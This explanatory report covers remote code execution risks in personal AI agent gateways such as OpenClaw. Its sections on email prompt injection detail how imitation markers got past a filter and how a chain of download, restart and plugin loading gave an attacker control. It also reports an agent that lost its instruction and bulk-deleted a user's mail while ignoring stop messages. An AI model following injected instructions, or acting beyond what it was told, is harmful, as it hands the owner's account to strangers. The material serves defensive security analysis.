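# Remote code execution risks in personal AI agent gateways with access to a user's computer and email

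## What is a personal AI agent gateway?

A personal AI agent gateway is a program that a person installs on their own computer to connect a large language model to their messaging apps, email, files and command line. The owner writes to it on WhatsApp or Telegram, and the program carries out the actions that the model proposes, such as answering a message, moving a file or running a script. Because it runs continuously, it can also start work without a request, at a set time or when an email arrives.

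Most public evidence about personal AI agent gateways concerns OpenClaw, an open-source project that the developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025 and that was previously named Clawdbot and then Moltbot. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026), OpenClaw differs from an ordinary chatbot in that it can act on the host machine by reading and writing local files, running operating-system commands, writing and executing code, and installing extensions from an online marketplace. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) observes on his weblog that "Claw" has become a name for the whole category, which he describes as agents that generally run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging services, and both act on direct instructions and schedule tasks.

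### The parts, and where each one runs

The *gateway* itself is the always-on program that connects message channels, a language model and tools, and controls which requests go ahead. In OpenClaw this is one process. According to *Gateway*, a set of third-party notes on the source code, that process holds the channel connections, the code that runs the agent, the scheduler, the memory and the browser-based control page. It runs under the operating-system account that started it. On a personal computer that is normally the owner's account, so the gateway has the same access as the *user session*, meaning it can read, change and run whatever the logged-in account can. Some owners run it on a separate small computer, such as a Mac mini or a Raspberry Pi.

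A *channel* is a messaging service that the gateway uses to receive and send messages. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* lists WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. The messaging company's servers carry the messages, and the gateway signs in to them with an account the owner has linked.

The model usually runs on the servers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, under the owner's subscription or access key, though some people run a smaller model locally. It becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop where it can call tools and read their results. A *tool* is a function the model may call. In February 2026, Willison asked his OpenClaw to list its tools, and the list included reading, writing and editing files, searching the web, fetching pages, controlling a browser, and running shell commands. The *shell tool* matters most for remote code execution because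 it accepts any command that the operating system accepts. Tools run on the gateway's machine with the gateway's rights unless the owner has set up a *sandbox*, a restricted environment with less access than the user has.

Each conversation with the agent is an *agent session*, with its own history and sometimes its own permissions. A family group chat and a private chat with the owner can be two agent sessions on one gateway, though OpenClaw's security model assumes a single trusted operator for all of a gateway's sessions.

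A *node* is another device, such as a phone or computer, that connects to the gateway and takes commands from it. Through a node, the agent can use the device's camera, get its location or record its screen. The owner must approve a new device before the gateway gives it a token for later connections, but the gateway can automatically approve a connection from the machine it runs on.

Two further parts bring in material from outside. An *add-on* is a skill or plugin from outside the core program that gives the agent instructions or code. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) divides a skill into a description of when it applies, natural-language instructions, and supporting files, which may include scripts. A skill can therefore be mostly prose and still change what happens on the machine. A *mail hook* passes each new email to the agent without the user asking. In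 the Gmail version, described in OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub*, Google's notification service sends a notice of new mail to a public web address, and a tunnel carries the notice to a helper program on the user's machine. The helper, which has a login to the mailbox, then passes the mail to the gateway.

### From a message to an action

Suppose the owner asks on Telegram, "Has the plumber's invoice arrived?" The gateway first checks who sent the message. On most chat channels, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway answers a private message from an unknown sender with a pairing code and doesn't process the message until the owner approves that contact. Here the sender is the owner, so the gateway accepts the message and attaches it to the right agent session.

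It then assembles the *context*, the complete text the model works from. The context typically contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the conversation history, anything relevant from memory, and, at the end, the new message. The model's only information about the owner's mailbox and its own abilities comes from this text. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls context assembly the most consequential engineering decision in any agentic system.

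The gateway sends the context to the model provider, and the model returns either a plain reply, which ends the run, or a tool call. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and gives its parameters. Here it might request a mailbox search for the plumber's name. The gateway, not the model, runs the tool, after checking the request against any rules the owner has set. These rules may include an *approval*, which requires a person to confirm an action first, or an *allowlist*, which names the only senders, tools, programs or addresses that the gateway will permit.

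The gateway adds the search result, including the text of any email it found, to the context. It then calls the model again, and the model may call another tool, such as one that opens the attachment. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply, which the gateway sends to Telegram and saves in the session's history. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* gives the official sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence, with runs in the same session handled one at a time.

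Context has a size limit, so when a history grows too long, the gateway replaces parts of it with a summary. This is called compaction. In February 2026 a user named Summer Yue reported that she had told her OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. The agent had followed this instruction on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, the instruction was lost from the context, and the agent began deleting mail in bulk through the shell tool. Screenshots that Willison reproduces show her sending "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone while the deletions continued. She stopped them by running to the computer. This is one user's account of an accident, with no attacker involved, but it shows the difference between an instruction in the context, which the model may lose or disregard, and an approval rule,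 which the gateway enforces outside the model.

### The morning-mail assistant

One example will serve throughout. A user sets up an assistant that summarises new mail each morning, drafts replies for the user to check, and files invoices in a folder. At seven o'clock the gateway's scheduler starts a run. The agent reads what came in overnight, sends a summary to the user's Telegram, leaves draft replies in the mailbox and saves attached invoices to a folder on the computer. (With a mail hook, each message would start a run of its own as it arrived.)

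This is a modest and realistic use. In its version 2.0 announcement, OpenClaw offers a nearly identical starter project, an agent that watches the inbox for emails from a child's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI* also lists staying on top of email first among the tasks fans give OpenClaw.

The job needs little access. What a typical installation gives is much broader:

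| Part of the job | Access the job needs | Access typically given |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise new mail | Read messages that arrived since the last run | The whole mailbox, including deletion |
| Draft replies | Save drafts | Send mail as the user |
| File invoices | Create files in one folder | Read, write and edit files across the user's account |
| Deliver the summary | Send a message to the user on one channel | Send messages across conversations and channels |
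| No part of it | None | Shell commands, a web browser, any connected nodes |

The right-hand column combines the tool list from Willison's installation, the powers that Zheng and colleagues describe, and the messaging default in OpenClaw's own documentation, though individual set-ups vary. The gap exists because people install a gateway for many jobs at once, and the broad tools cover jobs they have not thought of yet. In Yue's case, the agent used the shell tool even for her mailbox, which it handled by running a command-line mail program.

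### Injection, code execution and the numbering of flaws

*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that the agent reads, which the model follows as if the user had given them. Wang and colleagues list webpages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs as content that can contain these instructions. For the morning-mail assistant, this would be an email that asks the agent to do something other than summarize.

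*Remote code execution* (RCE) means that an outsider runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. Security teams rank it among the worst outcomes because the code can usually do anything that the program it entered through can do. In conventional software, RCE requires a programming error. A gateway with a shell tool, however, runs code as part of its normal work, and Zheng and colleagues stress that prompt injection does not depend on any vulnerability in the framework.

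A *CVE number* identifies a publicly known software flaw in a catalogue that vendors and researchers share. CVE-2026-25253, for instance, is a flaw in early OpenClaw versions that let an attacker take over a gateway after its owner clicked a malicious link. The catalogue covers defects in programs, so it may never include an incident in which an agent follows instructions in a deceptive email while every component works as designed.

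A *CVSS score* rates the severity of such a flaw from 0 to 10, and scores of 9.0 and above are critical. News reports normally quote the base score, which reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage would follow. It does not estimate how likely an attack is or how many people run the affected version.

### OpenClaw from November 2025 to late 2026

OpenClaw began as a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its names through the version history of the project's front page, where it first appears as "Warelay" on 24 November 2025. On 3 December it became CLAWDIS, "WhatsApp Gateway for AI Agents", and by 19 December its subtitle was "Personal AI Assistant". It became Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. Early security reports use the name that was current when they were written.

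OpenClaw grew very fast. Willison counted over 114,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, when the project was two months old. By mid-February he counted 196,000, along with 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors. Wang and colleagues later put the star count above 330,000. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. A star is only a bookmark, so it tracks attention better than use. OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new installations, or "claws", a week in mid-2026, but didn't explain how it counted them.

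In February 2026 Steinberger announced in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future* that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation and stay open source. China's industry ministry had already warned that a badly configured installation could expose its user to cyberattacks and data breaches. The OpenClaw Foundation is now an American non-profit with paid staff. Its donors include OpenAI and the University of Michigan, its largest donor. Steinberger still makes the main technical decisions while working for OpenAI, so the foundation's independence depends partly on OpenAI's commitments.

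OpenClaw 2.0, numbered 2026.8.1, came out at the end of August 2026 after nearly seven weeks without a release, unusually long for a project that had shipped 106 releases in 230 days. TechSpot (2026) reports 933 contributors and more than 16,000 merged code changes, about half of all the changes the project had ever merged. The new installer looks for AI subscriptions, access keys and local models already on the computer, and it leaves most configuration until after the first conversation. This makes the program easier for newcomers, but they also see fewer of its settings before they start using it. The release added a sandbox for untrusted code. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Register, reports that the sandbox was off by default.

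OpenClaw remains active. Its October release, *v2026.10.1* (2026), added full backups and a way to discover installed skills, and the project revised its security documentation in November.

### Other gateways and desktop assistants

Several smaller programs share the same design. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who singled out NanoClaw, which has a core of about 4,000 lines of code and runs everything in containers by default. Karpathy also named nanobot, zeroclaw, ironclaw and picoclaw. Zheng and colleagues cite a security evaluation that covered OpenClaw, AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. Larger companies build on OpenClaw directly. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs it with NVIDIA's own models and a runtime meant to contain it, and Microsoft Scout uses OpenClaw technology for always-on workplace agents with their own identities.

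Desktop assistants from the model companies only partly meet the definition. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code, its programming agent, a remote-control feature that lets a user send requests from a phone to a session on their own computer. When Willison tried it, he had to approve every new action. Anthropic's more general assistant, Cowork, gained scheduled tasks at the same time. It could run a morning-mail job, for example, but only while the computer was awake and the application was open.

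## Why does access to a user's session amount to the power to run code?

An operating system decides what a running program, or *process*, may do mainly by looking at the account that started it. When a process tries to open a file, the system checks whether the file's permissions allow that account to open it. Any program that the process starts runs under the same account. If the owner of the morning-mail assistant starts the gateway from their own login, then the gateway, the shell tool, any command the tool runs and any script that command starts all act as the owner.

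### What the gateway inherits

A process running in the owner's session can open any file that the owner can open without a further password, including documents, photographs and saved messages. Some of these files give access to other machines. An *SSH key*, for example, is a file that proves a person's identity to another computer, and programmers use such keys to log in to servers and upload code. Unless the key has its own passphrase, a process that can read it can log in to the same servers as the owner.

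Browsers store *cookies*, small records that show a website that a visitor has already signed in. Browsers protect cookies to varying degrees, but an agent that controls the owner's browser profile can use the sites where the owner is signed in without copying the cookies. Many command-line programs also store *tokens*, strings of characters that stand in for a password.

The gateway also stores its own secrets. According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, one folder in the owner's home directory holds the WhatsApp login, the list of approved contacts, the credentials for the model provider and complete transcripts of past conversations. The documentation warns that any process with access to the files can read the transcripts.

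Someone with access to the session can also connect to other devices from inside the user's network. A printer, a file server or a router's settings page may accept connections from inside the home that it would refuse from the internet. Some programs trust any connection from the same computer, as the gateway does when it automatically approves a new device on its own machine.

A user's session does not normally include administrator rights, and the system requires a password to change system files or other people's accounts. On some machines the account can take those rights without a password, either because somebody set it up that way or because the system still accepts one typed a few minutes earlier. Anyone with access to the session can then control the whole computer.

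OpenClaw recommends running an agent shared by a company team on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, under its own operating-system user, with no sign-in to personal Apple or Google accounts or to a personal password manager. A gateway on someone's everyday laptop usually runs under that person's own user, with their personal accounts and password manager signed in.

### Why the operating system cannot tell the agent from the user

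When the agent opens an invoice, the operating system receives a request that specifies an identity, a file and an operation, but no reason. The request is the same whether the owner asked for the invoice on Telegram or a sentence in a stranger's email led the model to open it. Only the model's context could show which of these happened, and the operating system never receives it.

The mail provider also has difficulty telling which actions the owner authorised, because the gateway signs in with the owner's token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says generally that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

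Some systems separate the programs of a single user. Phones keep each app's files apart, and macOS asks before a program first opens certain folders. These protections help against programs that don't need those folders, but a gateway needs them to do its work, so the owner clicks "allow" at the start. The permission then covers whatever the gateway does in them.

Unusual behaviour is also harder to spot in an agent than in an ordinary application with a fixed set of functions, because an agent writes and runs new code in response to outside input. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that an IBM Research team carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One of the development teams had relied on the logging and monitoring of a cloud platform that already hosted ordinary applications. The researchers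 compare an agent to an insider whom someone else can control.

### Why removing the shell tool is not enough

Switching off the shell tool is worthwhile because it removes the most direct way to run code. Other ways remain if the agent keeps its other tools, because programs constantly load code and settings from files. A command-line window reads a start-up file whenever it opens. The operating system starts a list of programs at login, a scheduler runs a list of jobs, and editors load extensions from a folder. The user's account can normally write to its own copies of all of these, because they hold the user's preferences.

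Write access to a place from which programs automatically load code is delayed code execution. An attacker who controls a file there decides what runs the next time a program loads it, and that program may be unrelated to the gateway. The attacker has to wait, perhaps until the owner next logs in, but needs no shell tool. For the morning-mail assistant, the relevant control is to restrict writing to the invoice folder, which is the only place its job requires it to write. No program loads anything from that folder automatically.

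OpenClaw's documentation tells owners to treat skill folders as trusted code because a changed skill can take effect on the agent's next turn. Plugins run inside the gateway's own process. The agent's scheduling tool can create jobs that continue after the conversation ends, so a single bad instruction in an email can keep having effects.

Access to settings can also give an attacker influence over command execution, as a flaw that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed in April 2026 shows. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the agent had a tool for changing the gateway's configuration, and a guard checked each change against a hand-written list of protected settings. The list did not keep up as the configuration grew, so a model acting on injected instructions could save changes that affected command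 execution, network behaviour or the forwarding of credentials, and those changes could survive a restart. The maintainers replaced the list with a short list of permitted settings, and the gateway now refuses the agent's changes to any other setting. GitLab's advisory database records a related flaw in which the installer did not strictly check where it wrote files, so the description inside a skill could make it write outside that skill's folder.

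Restricting the shell tool is also difficult. One product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was an assistant that diagnosed reported bugs in code repositories. Its developers had allowed only certain commands, banned dangerous options for some of them and blocked the redirection of output into files. The testers still ran code of their choice, because the developers had approved programs by name and some of those programs have lesser-known features that start other programs. Proper isolation would have limited the damage, but the assistant's container could connect to outside servers and reach storage that held copies of other customers' repositories.

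### The confused deputy

The question of whose authority a program uses when it acts for somebody else long predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

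The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component had broken a rule. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the operators who had installed it, with no way to specify which authority applied to a particular write. Checking file names would not have solved this. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one, so the list of forbidden names would have needed constant revision (OpenClaw's configuration guard failed in much this way nearly four decades later). Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler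 choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for a file they were entitled to write, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. UT Austin's lecture *The Confused Deputy* contrasts this with *ambient authority*, the authority a process has because it runs under a certain account. In the lecture's version, a small launcher program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, which then needs no general right to open files on the user's behalf.

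The morning-mail agent is a deputy with the owner's ambient authority. If it follows an instruction in a stranger's message, the gateway uses the owner's rights to carry out that instruction. The comparison with Hardy's compiler is imperfect, because the compiler did what it was programmed to do for a legitimate user, and its only error was in which permission it used. The agent can also mistake a stranger's instructions for those of someone entitled to give them.

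Capabilities would limit what the agent can access, but they would not correct the model's misunderstanding. If the seven o'clock run held capabilities only for what its job needs, it could not reach the SSH key even if an email led the model to try. The run could still produce a false summary or a misleading draft. Ordinary desktop computers use traditional permissions, and Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities on top of these sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

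### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two more recent rules try to tell people in advance which combinations of access are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data.

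Willison argues that if an agent can read private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out, an attacker can easily trick it into finding private data and sending it to them. Language models follow instructions in whatever they read, and they cannot reliably rank those instructions by source because the program joins everything into one sequence before the model processes it. He calls email a perfect source of untrusted content, since anyone who knows the address can write to the agent. When researchers found such problems in commercial products, he notes, the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. Personal gateways very often combine tools from several sources, and then no vendor is in a position to block that route.

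Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It holds that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties within one session if its developers want to avoid the most serious consequences:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

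If a task needs all three and cannot continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

The important difference is in [C]. To *change state* is to alter something, for instance by deleting a file, changing a setting or running a program. An attacker who wants to wipe the owner's disk or plant code for later doesn't need to get data out, so the trifecta doesn't describe that attack. Willison acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), writing that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomed Meta's addition. The Rule of Two is therefore more relevant to remote code execution, though an attacker who can run code under the owner's account can usually steal data easily too.

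By the trifecta test, the morning-mail assistant is fairly safe if it has only the access its job needs. It reads private mail and untrusted mail, but it can't send messages to strangers. The one remaining leak is through links in the summaries it sends to the owner's Telegram. Willison counts a link that the user might click as external communication, because its address can contain stolen information. The gateway would therefore have to remove links or permit only known ones.

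The Rule of Two is harder to satisfy. Meta uses an email assistant as its example and considers three ways to make one safe. Developers could remove [A] by letting the assistant process mail only from trusted senders, but the morning summary is supposed to cover new mail from anyone, and an attacker could take over a friend's account. They could remove [B] by taking away all sensitive data, but that would leave nothing worth summarising. Or they could restrict [C] by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

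The third option fits the example reasonably well. The owner checks the drafts, and the summary goes only to the owner. But the job also files invoices, and creating a file is a change of state that nobody approves. Taken literally, the rule would give the job all three properties because of one PDF in one folder. A sensible reader would make an exception, but only after checking that nothing loads code from that folder. [C] covers both harmless and dangerous writes, so the rule still depends on somebody knowing where each change will be made.

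| Idea | Harm it concerns | Job with only the access it needs | Typical installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Use of one party's authority for another's purpose | A false summary, a bad draft or a stray file | The owner's whole account, for whoever steers the agent |
| Lethal trifecta | Theft of private data | Two of three, if the summary contains no unsafe links | All three |
| Rule of Two | Theft and harmful changes | All three if read literally; two if drafts need checking and writes are confined | All three, with no one present to approve |

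A typical installation fails both tests. It also runs at seven in the morning, when the owner may be asleep. An approval request then either delays the job or gets the owner into the habit of approving everything after waking up. Meta concedes that background processes are hard to fit into the rule, and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example because a user blindly confirms a warning.

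Counting properties *within a session* can also miss attacks that carry over from an earlier one. If an email causes the agent to save a note, a skill or a scheduled job, a later session may load it as trusted material. That session could pass the test because it read no email itself, even though the saved material came from one. Developers would need to treat anything the agent writes after exposure to untrusted content as untrusted too.

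### The one-trusted-operator model

OpenClaw's maintainers regard the agent's ability to run commands on the owner's machine as the purpose of the product. In May 2026, their security documentation assumed one trusted operator per gateway. By September, they had widened this to include a team whose members trust each other.

Under this model, everyone who can message an agent has the same authority to use its tools, even if they use separate sessions. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that a session's identifier routes a message to the right conversation but does not determine what the sender is allowed to do. By default, an agent outside a sandbox can read the other sessions on its gateway. OpenClaw expects people who do not trust each other to run separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

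The defaults follow from the same assumption. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off unless the owner configures it, and commands run on the gateway's machine without an approval prompt. The maintainers call the missing prompt an intentional choice about user experience, not a vulnerability in itself. They also close reports of prompt injection without action if the injection does not get past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. In the same documentation, they advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit what manipulation can achieve.

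This model defines who may talk to the agent, but it fits email badly. The sender of an email is not an operator, a team member or an approved contact, yet the text still reaches the language model. OpenClaw's documentation acknowledges that injection is possible even when only the owner can message the agent, and suggests having a separate agent without tools read untrusted material first. With the default settings, the gateway trusts only the owner, but once the owner connects a mailbox, it also reads text from anyone who emails them.

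### The dispute over the word "vulnerability"

Steinberger supported the maintainers' case with figures in a post on OpenClaw's blog. As of 30 April 2026, GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for the project since 10 January, or about twelve a day. This count includes every report filed, whether or not it was correct. The maintainers had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 in neither group. Of the 109 reports rated critical, they had published 14 and closed 95. They accepted about 13% of the critical reports and roughly 43% of the others.

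Steinberger lists "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" as one of the typical false reports. He is right about that one, because no outsider has chosen the code. He also describes a wider flood of poor reports, which in January led the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, to stop paying for bug reports.

The figures are less useful as evidence of safety, because the maintainers judge each report against a trust model they wrote themselves. Steinberger calls the document defining that model a triage tool. A report that shows an email causing a command to run could be entirely accurate and still count among the 746. By the project's own reckoning, 535 published advisories in under four months is a large number. Steinberger says the real bugs included authentication errors, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in handling approvals.

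His complaint about *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, is weaker. He objects that the researchers ran the agents with administrator rights, guardrails disabled, broad shell access and no sandbox, and then wrote as if this were the default setup. His objection is fair for the administrator rights and disabled guardrails. But according to OpenClaw's documentation from May, commands run without prompts by default, and the owner has to turn sandboxing on.

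In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) use public complaints to reach a different view. They collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026, and used two language models to pick out 1,218 candidates. They read these and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security issues in OpenClaw's public repository. Two annotators then matched each report to the *Common Weakness Enumeration* (CWE), which catalogues types of software weakness rather than the individual flaws that receive CVE numbers.

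The researchers found 521 instances of 59 types. Access control accounted for 184 of them, exposure of sensitive data for 96, injection for 87 and unsafe execution for 61. The rest involved stored secrets, networks, uncontrolled resource use and poor monitoring. The researchers conclude that these are recurring failures of trust boundaries, not isolated bugs. Untrusted text influences the model, the model calls a tool, and the tool has more access than the task requires.

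That sequence is what one would expect from a confused deputy, but the count is weaker evidence than it appears. Akhond and colleagues state that a label means a report contained evidence of a weakness, and that they did not confirm whether anyone could exploit it. About 63% of the instances come from Reddit, where a single post could yield several. The quotation in the paper's title comes from a user who was warning about what a malicious email *could* do, not reporting an incident. Another post complained of disabled sandboxing, which is the product's documented default. The 521 instances therefore show which problems people talk about and how these problems resemble each other, but neither they nor the maintainers' 1,309 advisories measure how often gateways are compromised.

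Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two different problems. In a *software flaw*, the gateway permits something that its own rules forbid. CVE-2026-25253, which allowed a takeover through a malicious link, was such a flaw, and a corrected version removes it. The other problem is *authority misused as designed*, in which every check works but the agent uses its permission to read files and run commands for the wrong person. A patch cannot prevent this without also removing something the owner installed the gateway to do, so the remedies are narrower permissions, approvals and isolation.

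The configuration flaw from April began with a manipulated model, which the maintainers would have dismissed on its own. They published the flaw with a high severity rating because the model had bypassed a guard meant to separate it from the operator, and their advisory states that the model is not a trusted party. An injected email that ran a command by bypassing an approval rule would qualify as a vulnerability for the same reason. If the owner had never set up an approval rule, the same email could run the same command, but it would not count as a vulnerability because it would not have bypassed any boundary.

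The developers of the bug-fixing assistant took the same view as OpenClaw's, telling Eykholt and colleagues that anyone who tagged an issue for the agent was consenting to "any and all actions" it performed. But the testers had hidden instructions in the issue text that the assistant received and a person reading the page would not see. Someone who tagged the issue would have agreed to let the assistant work on the bug report without knowing that it contained someone else's commands. Similarly, an owner who schedules a summary for seven o'clock has agreed only to a summary, but even a fully updated gateway will start that run with full access to the owner's account.

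## How can an email make the agent run an attacker's code?

An email leads to code execution when the model treats part of it as a request and returns a tool call to carry it out. Whether the owner has to do anything first depends on how the mail reaches the model.

### Mail that arrives unasked and mail that the agent fetches

With a mail hook, each new email starts a run in a separate agent session. In *BrokenClaw Part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet reports that the gateway posts a summary to the owner's main session when the run finishes. Security researchers call this kind of attack *zero-click* because the owner does not have to request anything or open the email.

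A separate session offers limited protection because, according to OpenClaw, it does not restrict the agent's tools or its workspace, the folder that holds its working files. Unless the owner names another agent, the hook uses the default one, with every tool the owner has given it for other purposes. The gateway requires a secret token from the helper program, but OpenClaw says the token only grants entry and does not identify the sender. The helper uses the same token for all mail, regardless of who sent it.

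With a mail tool, the agent fetches the mail when the owner asks for a summary. The attacker has to wait for that request, but it is a routine one. The morning-mail assistant falls between the two arrangements, because it uses a mail tool but the scheduler makes the request.

| | Mail hook | Mail tool, on request | Morning-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the run | The arrival of an email | A message from the owner | The scheduler, at seven o'clock |
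| What the owner must do | Nothing after set-up | Ask for a summary | Nothing after set-up |
| Who chooses the time | The sender | The owner | The owner, in advance |
| How email text reached the model in early 2026 | In a user message, with a warning | As a tool result | As a tool result |

### How the email appears in the model's context

A program sends text to a model as a list of messages, each with a *role*. In OpenAI's format, standing instructions normally have the system or developer role, the owner's requests have the user role, the results of tool calls have the tool role, and the model's own replies have the assistant role. The roles rank messages by authority, and a tool result has less authority than a user's message.

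In February 2026 the Gmail hook put the whole email inside a message with the user role, so a stranger's text had the same standing as the owner's requests. veganmosfet asked the project to use the tool role instead. Another suggestion was for the hook to send a fixed request to check the mailbox, so that the agent would fetch the email as a tool result.

To compensate, the gateway added a warning and a pair of markers. The warning described the content as external and untrusted, and told the model to ignore any instructions in the email to run system commands, delete data, reveal sensitive information or write to third parties. It also told the model not to run commands mentioned in the content "unless explicitly appropriate for the user's actual request". An exception like this is hard to avoid because owners want agents to act on emails. But in a hook run, the owner has made no request,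 and an attacker can invent one.

One marker opened the untrusted block and another closed it. An attacker could try writing the closing marker into the email so that the text after it would seem to come from outside the block. To prevent this, the gateway replaced any copies of its markers in each email, but it only matched their exact wording. A language model can still treat a slightly altered marker as a real one, and veganmosfet's emails used altered markers to get past the filter.

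Version 2026.2.21-2 added a random identifier to each pair of markers. The gateway generates it from eight random bytes, which allows about 18 quintillion possibilities, so an attacker can't guess it. An ordinary program would compare the identifiers and treat a closing marker without the right one as plain text, but a language model doesn't reliably make that comparison. When veganmosfet repeated the attack with imitation markers that had no identifier, Claude Opus 4.6 still treated the enclosed text as the owner's. In its written reasoning, the model called the injected task "the user's actual request", the phrase used in the warning's exception.

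Roles, warnings and markers show the model where text came from, which may well make it less likely to follow instructions in an email. However, they do not limit which tool calls it can return. The gateway cannot enforce them afterwards either, because a tool call specifies a tool and its parameters but not the passage of the context that prompted it. Removing a tool prevents the model from using it, whatever the model concludes about the email.

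Some self-hosted model servers convert particular strings of characters into the special tokens that mark a change of role, so an email containing such a string could forge a message from the system. As a related protection, the gateway deletes the common strings of this kind before the model receives the text, according to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*. This fully blocks forgery with the strings on the list, but an email can still persuade the model without forging a role.

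### The February 2026 chain: from an email to an installed add-on

For the first demonstration, veganmosfet installed OpenClaw 2026.2.2-3 on a fresh Linux machine with the standard configuration and connected the Gmail hook as the documentation instructed. The agent ran without a sandbox, so it had the user's permissions. The attack worked with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though each model needed a differently written email. It also worked on later OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.21-2.

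The attack began when the model mistook part of the email for a request from the owner. In the version for GPT-5.2, the attacker's text resembled an error report followed by the owner's plan for fixing the fault. In the version for Opus 4.6, a single email looked like two harmless emails with a message from the owner between them. In its reasoning, the model listed all three and gave priority to the supposed message from the owner. Putting the email in the tool role would have removed this particular ambiguity. OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* now recommends a surer control, which is to send mail to a separate reading agent that has almost no tools. The model could make the same mistake there, but the result would be a bad summary.

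The agent then downloaded a set of files from a public code-sharing site into its workspace. Nothing restricted its commands, its file writes or the sites it could contact, though reading mail requires none of these powers. Removing the shell and file-writing tools from the run that read the mail would have stopped the attack at this step. Requiring the owner's approval would also have stopped it, provided the owner read the request, because the request would have shown a download the owner had not asked for.

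Next the agent restarted the gateway. A restart is harmless in itself, but it makes the gateway look for new add-ons. Mail tasks don't need restarts, so the gateway could block them in any session that reads mail. The reading agent that OpenClaw recommends has no access to the shell or the gateway's controls.

When the gateway started, it searched a workspace folder for plugins, found the downloaded one and ran its code inside the gateway's own process. This gave the attacker remote control of the machine with the user's rights. The gateway trusted the files because of the folder they were in and checked no signature to verify who wrote them. Requiring the owner to explicitly trust a workspace plugin before it loads would have stopped the attack even at this stage. The maintainers added that requirement in version 2026.3.12 (Positive Technologies, *PT-2026-27289 · Npm · Openclaw*, 2026).

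veganmosfet found that both models detected injections very reliably and categorically refused to run code that looked malicious. But the instructions in the emails were only to download files and restart, which is routine maintenance, and the model did not inspect the downloaded files. The harm came from what the gateway did automatically afterwards. A model that judges each action separately can approve every step of such an attack.

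Only the last step received a CVE number. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) rates its severity at 8.4 and describes a user running OpenClaw from inside a malicious folder, but does not mention email. The earlier steps were permitted behaviour, and veganmosfet agrees that the software worked as designed and documented. The patch therefore did not change an email's influence over the agent's commands.

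The number of emails that failed before these succeeded is unknown, so the demonstration proves that the chain was possible but not how likely it was to work. The chance of success may have been low for a less skilled attacker. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw instance running the same Opus 4.6 failed.

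### Reading mail on request: Claude Desktop in 2025 and OpenClaw in March 2026

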